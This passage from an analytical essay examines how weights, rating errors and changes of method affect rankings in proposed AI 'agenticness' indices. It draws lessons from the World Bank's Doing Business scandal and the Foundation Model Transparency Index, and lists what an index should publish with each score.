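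Stating the index's purpose helps more than any of these percentages. With the weights from the earlier example of an index for predicting loss of control, 25% on autonomy and 35% on generality, Waymo leads as long as efficacy gets more than 10%. With the liability weights, 40% on autonomy and 10% on generality, Waymo leads however the builder divides the rest. Someone could still defend putting Claude first for loss of control because a car that can only drive can't do much to escape control. They would have to argue that generality matters more than autonomy and efficacy combined.

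### Changing one rating

The levels are judgments too, and a second rater might have chosen differently. If Claude's autonomy were 4 instead of 3, the two systems would tie under equal weights, and Waymo would lead in only half of all weightings. They would also tie if Claude's generality were 4, but Waymo would lead in 5/9 of weightings. The table covers every change of one level. Since only the difference between the systems matters, raising Claude's level has the same effect as lowering Waymo's.

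| Dimension | Waymo's share if the change favors Claude | Waymo's share if the change favors Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 50% | 83% |
| Efficacy | 50% | 83% |
| Goal complexity | 50% | 88% |
| Generality | 56% | 100% |

Each of the four changes in Claude's favor produces a tie under equal weights. A one-level change on one dimension can therefore eliminate Waymo's lead or, if it raises the car's generality to 3, make that lead impossible to reverse.

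Some of these changes would be easy to defend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude a 3 for efficacy because it acts mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly through calls to other software. Their grid has no column for direct digital action, and a rater who considered it closer to physical action than to influence through people would give the same intermediate impact a 4. A rater could also give the car a 3 for efficacy, because their definition of minor impact includes effects confined to a narrow domain, and they acknowledge that the car is confined to transport. Raising Claude's goal complexity to 5 would be much harder to justify, because it would mean that Claude generates its own goals without bound.

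Random mistakes by a fairly accurate rater can leave about as much doubt over first place as perfect ratings with unknown weights. Suppose each of the eight ratings for the two systems independently has an 80% chance of matching the published level, a 10% chance of being one level too high and a 10% chance of being one level too low. Under equal weights, Waymo would lead in 67% of cases, Claude would lead in 11%, and the two would tie in the rest.

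An entry test is more sensitive still. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which rejects the idea of a "single agency ladder", sorts AI systems by the elements of agency they contain. Each element scores 1 if it has its own mechanism in the system, 1/2 if it is partial or implicit, and 0 if it is absent. To count as an agent, a system needs at least a partial score on all five of these:

- standing intent, meaning commitments that persist
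- perception of its situation
- appraisal of how much a situation matters
- selection of behavior within constraints
- revision in response to feedback

A chatbot without persistent memory fails on appraisal because it judges each message separately, while a chat assistant that keeps a model of its task and user passes. Raising one element's score from 0 to 1/2 would change the average of the five by only 0.1, but it can change whether the system counts as an agent. The paper therefore recommends marking any such borderline score as critical to the placement and reporting the alternative result next to it. The builder of a weighted index could do the same for every rating where a one-level change would swap the ranks of two neighboring systems.

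### Six systems on the Autonomous Agency Scale

Presgraves rated six newer products on seven dimensions of self-direction. Hermes and Manus are general task agents, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Airi is the companion system that Presgraves developed. Each cell shows the active score, for a system in use, followed by the ambient score, for an idle system.

| | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
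|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
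| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Average | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

The weights hardly affect the active ranking. In 12 of the 15 pairs, one system dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Hermes and Manus tie on every dimension. The other two pairs are Claude Code with Siri and Claude Code with ChatGPT. Claude Code trails both by one level on temporal persistence, the ability to keep memory and identity between sessions, but leads or ties on everything else. It therefore stays ahead of Siri in 23/24 of weightings and ahead of ChatGPT in 35/36. If the other six dimensions have equal weights, Siri overtakes Claude Code only when temporal persistence has more than about 45% of the total weight, and ChatGPT does so only when it has more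 than 50%.

The idle ranking is nearly as stable. One system again dominates the other in 12 of the 15 pairs. The remaining three pairs all involve Siri, whose only idle score above zero is a 2 for temporal persistence. ChatGPT ranks above Siri in 17/18 of weightings, Manus in 8/9 and Claude Code in 3/4.

This stability is less impressive than it looks because the active scores of Hermes, Manus and Claude Code differ by only one level on one dimension, which leaves very little for different weights to reorder. The scale separates kinds of product (task agents, assistants, a companion) much better than it separates products of the same kind, which are what a buyer would usually choose among.

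Airi, active or idle, ranks first under any weights, but changing the weights can't correct for any bias in its developer's ratings, and the ratings of the other five systems are provisional. If an outside rater had scored Airi one level lower on every active dimension, it would still lead Hermes and Manus under equal weights, by 2.71 to 2.43, but only in 7/9 of all weightings, because both would score higher than Airi on environmental agency and goal formation.

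The idle ranking is more robust under a similar test. If a rater rejected Presgraves's view that Airi's timer is not a schedule, and lowered all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 to 2, Airi would still score at least as high as Hermes on every dimension. It would keep its rank, but its lead would shrink from 2.00 points to 0.29.

### Blending active and idle scores

The two rankings differ mainly in where they put ChatGPT, which is last when active and third when idle. Presgraves credits it with features that prepare research overnight and run tasks on a schedule. Claude Code and Manus do some scheduled work too, but otherwise mostly stop between tasks. A builder who wanted one number per system would have to decide how much the active score counts. With equal weights on the seven dimensions, the order would be:

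| Weight on the active score | Order |
|---|---|
| More than 4/5 | Airi, Hermes, Manus, Claude Code, Siri, ChatGPT |
| Between 2/7 and 4/5 | Airi, Hermes, Manus, Claude Code, ChatGPT, Siri |
| Between 1/7 and 2/7 | Airi, Hermes, Manus, ChatGPT, Claude Code, Siri |
| Less than 1/7 | Airi, Hermes, ChatGPT, Manus, Claude Code, Siri |

These limits follow from the gaps in the averages. Claude Code leads ChatGPT by 5/7 of a point when active and trails it by 2/7 when idle. The two tie when 5 × (active share) equals 2 × (idle share), which happens at an active share of 2/7. ChatGPT trails Siri by 1/7 of a point when active but leads it by 4/7 when idle, so it ranks above Siri at any active share below 4/5.

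Blending also makes the dimension weights matter more. Claude Code leads ChatGPT under 97% of weightings on the active scores and under none of them on the idle scores. It leads under 81% (29 of 36) on an even blend of the two.

Presgraves reports the two averages side by side, refuses to blend them, and describes how to weight them by duty cycle (the share of time a system spends at work) as an open problem. The calculation supports keeping them separate. Within each band, people can disagree widely about the seven weights and still get almost the same ranking. Once the bands are blended, whether ChatGPT ranks third or sixth depends on a single new number, and the ratings give no basis for choosing it.

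The obvious weight, the share of the day in which a system is in use, gives odd results. Claude Code would get a blended score of 1.14 for someone who uses it eight hours a day and 0.64 for someone who uses it one hour a day. If each person used ChatGPT for as long as Claude Code, ChatGPT would rank below Claude Code for the first person and above it for the second. The products and their permissions are the same in both cases, so the score would mostly reflect people's working hours.

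A blend can be justified if the purpose of the index determines the weights. A regulator who worried only about what systems do while nobody is watching could put all the weight on the idle scores, but the idle average by itself would work just as well and be easier to interpret.

### Two more sets of ratings

Few other published ratings cover several systems. Bent gave four examples illustrative levels on five dimensions, and no choice of weights can reverse the order of any of the six pairs. The theoretical research system is advanced on all five dimensions. The characters of Smallville, a simulated town in which language models play the residents, are intermediate or better on all five. A personal assistant built on a language model is intermediate except in learning, where it only reaches the threshold level, and the robot vacuum cleaner matches or trails it throughout. Each system is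 therefore at least as high as the next on every dimension, even at the lower end of the ranges that Bent gave Smallville. But examples chosen to illustrate a scale from simple to sophisticated will tend to line up like this, so they are weak evidence of how competing products would compare.

*What is Agenticness, anyway?* (2026), by the owner of a directory of AI tools, describes a larger index that scores 18 coding agents from 0 to 4 on each of nine dimensions, for a maximum total of 36. When the directory used eight dimensions, Cline, an open-source coding agent, came fourth behind Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, although visitors clicked on it more than on any other coding agent. The owner looked for a dimension that would explain this and added "operator sovereignty", which covers open code, a free choice of model and transparent pricing. In the new ranking, Cline tied for first with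 Windsurf on 19 points, while Claude Code and Cursor were among five tools with 18.

The owner published sovereignty scores for some tools, which are enough to test how the new dimension's weight affects their ranking. Cline scores 3, Claude Code 2 and Cursor 1. Without sovereignty, Cursor would have 17 points and the other two 16 each, so Cline ranks above Cursor only if sovereignty has more than half the weight of each other dimension. In the same revision, the owner also tightened the scoring of adaptation and changed how reliability works, so the new dimension may not account for all of Cline's rise.

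Sovereignty is hard to defend as part of agenticness, because a tool doesn't act with less human direction when its code is public. The dimensions should also be chosen before anyone sees which tools they favor, but the owner first saw which tool the ranking didn't favor and then searched for a dimension that would favor it. Popularity may be a fair test of a buying guide, but it is not evidence of how independently a tool acts.

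Another dimension, safety, can offset autonomy in the total. Agentic Directory's *How Agenticness Works* describes the earlier version, which gives points for safety features such as permission systems and human oversight. A tool that starts asking for approval more often could gain a point for safety and lose one for autonomy, leaving its total unchanged even though people now direct it more closely. The page describes agenticness as a spectrum and not a quality rating, yet reliability and safety are both qualities a buyer would want.

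Rating errors also affect the rankings. An automated process scored the tools from public information, and the owner admits that the process gave the coding agent Devin 14 points based on marketing pages instead of product documentation. The owner thinks 17 or 18 would be right. A score of 17 would move Devin from 11th place to joint eighth, the same three-place rise as Cline's, and 18 would move it to joint third.

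### The data that would give a general answer

The share of pairs with a fixed order ranges from half, for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, to all, for Bent's. None of these lists represents the market, so the average of their shares is not a reliable estimate for a real index. A general estimate would require a larger set of current systems that nobody selected to illustrate a scale or to include their own product.

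The 30 products in the AI Agent Index would be a good start because Staufer and colleagues chose them by published criteria, but their catalogue doesn't yet contain the necessary ratings. It rates autonomy from 1 to 5, often as a range, such as 2 to 4 for ChatGPT Agent and 4 to 5 for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. For goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality, it records only that each product met the criteria for inclusion. Those criteria also exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which are the most likely to score high on autonomy and low on generality. An agenticness index meant to cover such systems would need to add some.

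Thirty products would need 480 ratings on the four dimensions if two independent raters scored two profiles per product (default and most agentic), as proposed earlier. Both profiles are necessary because a product's autonomy can vary, as ChatGPT Agent's does by two levels on the catalogue's scale. Under equal weights, a variation of that size would change a product's total by half a point, twice the gap between Waymo's car and Claude.

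If every individual rating were published, anyone could repeat the calculations above on all 435 pairs of products for each setting. They could count the pairs in which one product dominates the other and, for the remaining pairs, find the share of weightings that preserves the order. They could use weights from the survey described earlier instead of assuming that all weightings are equally likely. Repeating the count with each rater's levels would then show how many reversals come from the weights and how many from the ratings. The builder could use that result to decide whether to spend the next year's budget on a better survey or on more raters.

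## What happens to an index once people rely on it

The rankings so far don't account for how people react to being scored. Once a contract, an advertisement or a law depends on an agenticness score, developers have a reason to change the score, by altering the product or influencing the evidence used to score it. Governments had similar reasons to care about *Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company.

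### The Doing Business rankings

The *Doing Business* report began with five indicators for 133 countries and grew to 12 indicators for 190 countries, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Ten of the 12 indicators counted equally toward the overall ranking. Most of those ten described what a standard, imaginary company would face in a country's largest business city, such as the number of days it would need to register.

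Many governments set out to climb the ranking. Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Rwanda's development strategy for 2008–12 cited one of the report's indicators. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that governments changed their business regulations in response to being publicly ranked. They also ran an experiment on how ranks affect investors' views of a country and studied India's efforts to improve its position.

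Some of these reforms probably helped businesses, but a government could also concentrate on whatever the report measured. In India, the report covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform limited to those two cities could raise the country's rank.

In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions, and the World Bank paused the next one. Its corrections changed three of the four countries' ranks:

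| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

The Bank hired a law firm to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, attributed the changes to China's data to pressure from senior leadership at a time when the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed their account of her role. The lawyers also concluded that staff had probably altered Saudi Arabia's data to reward the country, an important client that was paying the Bank for advice.

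Readers of the published reports had little chance of noticing any of this, because the altered figures were plausible and the United Arab Emirates' rank did not change. The altered figures could also affect three other well-known indices of competitiveness and economic freedom, which used the report's indicators.

On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the *Doing Business* report. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already warned that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

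The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores ten topics, such as taxation and labor, and three pillars: the regulations themselves, the public services that support them, and how efficiently both work in practice. Company surveys supplement the experts' answers about the law, which makes it harder for a government to gain from a reform that exists only on paper. The Bank publishes no overall ranking, so its staff no longer have a single official rank to defend or adjust, though anyone can still produce one by averaging the three pillars.

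### When the criteria change

An index's scores can mislead even if nobody tampers with them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model, such as its training data or energy use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

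Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same between the two editions. The researchers added 55 new ones and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They also made some criteria stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for in the last stage of development.

Other things changed too. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports, while in 2025 only seven of 13 did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Wan and colleagues name new criteria, different companies and different reporting methods as possible causes of the drop, along with real changes in what companies disclose, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. The companies' scores provide part of the answer:

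| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58.0 | 40.7 | −17.3 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About two thirds of the drop disappears when only companies included in both years are compared. Most of the rest comes from Mistral and Anthropic, which did not write their own reports in 2025.

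Some of the drop reflects a real loss of openness. Mistral, for example, lost 37 points partly because its main model was no longer one that anyone could download. The average in the last row stayed stable even though IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Meta fell from 60 to 31. The effect of the new criteria remains unknown, because they could have raised some companies' scores and lowered others'.

The unchanged criteria give the cleanest comparison. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information these criteria cover. For example, OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

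Ranks can also change simply because an index adds economies. The Global Innovation Index covered 133 economies in 2024 (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index*, 2024) and 139 in 2025. An economy could therefore have dropped six places just because newcomers ranked above it.

### Recalculating past scores

The usual remedy for a change in method is to apply the new method to old data. Jiang and colleagues did this for the Worldwide Governance Indicators in December 2025. They added three sources, removed three others and dropped 27 political indicators, including some on freedom of assembly and satisfaction with democracy. They then recalculated every score back to 1996.

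They also stopped resetting the worldwide average to zero each year and introduced a 0 to 100 scale with fixed endpoints. A hypothetical country with the worst possible result on every global source would score 0, and one with the best would score 100. The new series can therefore show worldwide trends, such as a significant improvement in regulatory quality since 1996.

To explain the revision to users, Jiang and colleagues split each country's change in score for 2023 into a part due to the new selection of data and a part due to the new formula. The new selection of data accounted for most of the variation on five of the six dimensions, and the new formula accounted for most of it on the sixth, regulatory quality.

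An agenticness index could also separate the effect of new ratings from the effect of a new formula. Suppose a system scored 60 under the old version. It would score 64 with the new ratings and the old formula, and it scores 57 with both the new ratings and the new formula. The new ratings therefore raised the score by 4 points, and the new formula lowered it by 7. Changing the formula first might give a different split, so the builder should state the order.

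A drawback of recalculation is that it changes scores people have already used to make decisions. A company that lost a contract over last year's score needs to be able to see that score, even if the builder has replaced it. The builder should therefore keep every old edition online.

Rescoring past years also requires old data on the new questions. The governance indicators draw on sources that have published results for years, but the transparency researchers could not have rescored 2024 in the same way because they had never asked the companies many of the new questions. An agenticness index would often have the same difficulty, since developers withdraw old models and nobody can test them afterward. The AI Agent Index, which has kept only nine fields unchanged since its 2024 edition, archived every web page it linked to. That helps, but a new criterion may concern something that no archived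 page mentions.

If the builder changes the method and can't rescore old systems, they should start a new series. Otherwise readers will mistake the change of method for a change in the systems. They could have made this mistake when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests and the gap to open-weight models widened.

### What an outside audit checks

Builders can also ask the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) to audit their index. The builder provides the framework, the data and the method of calculation, and the auditors report on how well they fit together. The Global Innovation Index includes its audit as an appendix. According to the JRC (2025), the latest edition groups 78 indicators into 21 sub-pillars, seven pillars and two sub-indices before combining them.

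Audits of this index, such as the one by Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), cover most of the steps in the OECD Handbook. The auditors look for gaps, errors and extreme values in the data. They check whether each indicator correlates with its group, and they identify indicators that add little or point the wrong way. To test the ranking, the JRC's auditors have an established method. They draw 1,000 random sets of pillar weights and combine each set with two kinds of mean and two treatments of missing data. This produces 4,000 rankings, from which the published audit can give an interval for each economy's rank.

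An audit of this kind would improve an agenticness index, especially because the auditors have no stake in the ranking. But it tests whether the results follow sensibly from the data, not whether the data are true. Altering a few figures for one country out of 190 hardly changes any correlation, so a purely statistical audit of *Doing Business* could easily have missed the changes to China's score. To catch them, auditors would need access to the original questionnaires and a record of every later edit.

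The auditors of an agenticness index should therefore receive the raters' original forms as well as the final spreadsheet. They could pick some systems at random, score them again from the evidence and trace every difference.

### Developers as a source of evidence

Developers know far more about their products than any rater does, so an index can hardly do without their help, but that help also affects the scores. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Replying to the draft scores then raised a company's total by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

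Part of this gap may exist because secretive companies are less willing to write reports. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six criteria that depend on public material, such as terms of use. Companies with their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. This difference is much smaller than the overall gap, which suggests that a good part of a company's total depends on whether it took part.

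Every company that cares about its score on a transparency index wants a higher one. On an agenticness index, the same developer may want a high score when advertising to customers and a low one when dealing with its regulator. It could show customers a recording of its agent working unattended for two days and send the regulator a description of the default settings, under which the user approves every payment, and both might be accurate.

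The builder can limit this by deciding in advance what evidence each rating needs and using the same evidence for every purpose. Scoring both the default and the most agentic settings, as proposed earlier, would also prevent a developer from choosing whichever suits it. If the developer supplied the only evidence for a rating, the builder should state that in the entry.

Developers can also influence a score by withholding information. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 transparency criteria, and Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27. If an agenticness index scored missing information as zero, a developer that wanted a low score could get one by disclosing nothing. If the index instead reports a range of possible totals, a regulator can use the top of the range and a buyer the bottom, so withholding evidence does not help the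 developer with either.

Developers may also change the product in ways that affect the rating more than the risk. An agent that asks for approval 50 times an hour looks closely supervised, but its users may click "yes" without reading. Raters should look at how often people refuse or correct an action, not only at how often the agent asks.

The builder also needs to be independent. Paid advice damaged *Doing Business*, so the builder should not sell advice to the companies it scores. It should also not let anyone who negotiates with those companies edit the ratings.

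### Scores that go out of date

An annual index can usually keep up with changes in a country's laws, but AI products change too quickly. The transparency researchers scored each company's main model as of May 2025 and published the scores in December. OpenAI's score was for o3, though the company had released GPT-5 by then. The AI Agent Index describes products as they were on December 31, 2025, and 24 of its 30 agents had launched or received a major agentic update in the previous two years.

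Each score should include the date of its evidence and an expiry date, perhaps six months later. A system should be rated again sooner if it gets a new underlying model, a new kind of tool or different default approval settings, because a new permission can affect its agenticness as much as a new model can.

AI agents could reduce the work of keeping an index up to date. Wan and colleagues had an agent search for information on the six companies that did not write reports. For the average company, it found more information than the human team did on 13 criteria and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and identifying it took expertise. An index builder could use an agent to monitor release notes and flag possible changes, while people assign the levels.

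### What to publish with each score

A reader who doubts a score should be able to find out where it came from and calculate it again. The World Bank publishes the code and data behind the governance indicators, and a separate team at the Bank reviewed them. An agenticness index should publish at least this much with each score:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| System | Model, tools, permissions, approval settings and date |
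| Ratings | Each rater's level on every dimension, before and after discussion |
| Evidence | Archived sources, who supplied each one, and what the raters looked for but did not find |
| Weights | The numbers, the purpose they serve and the trade-offs they imply |
| Code and data | Whatever a stranger needs to reproduce the total |
| Version | Edition number, changes since the last edition, and the score under both |
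| Rank interval | Lowest and highest rank, and the choices the builder varied to find them |
| Corrections | Every later change to a rating, who requested it and the reason |
| Interests | Payments and other ties between the builder or raters and the developer |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the entry would list Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four levels, its rank of second out of four under equal weights, and its rank interval of first to second over all possible weights. It would also include a warning that Claude would tie for first if its efficacy were one level higher.

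Some evidence will be confidential, such as logs from a customer's business. An outside auditor could examine this evidence and publish a conclusion. The index entry would then state that the rating depends on material only the auditor has seen. If the developer won't show the evidence to anyone outside the company, the raters should score the system without it.
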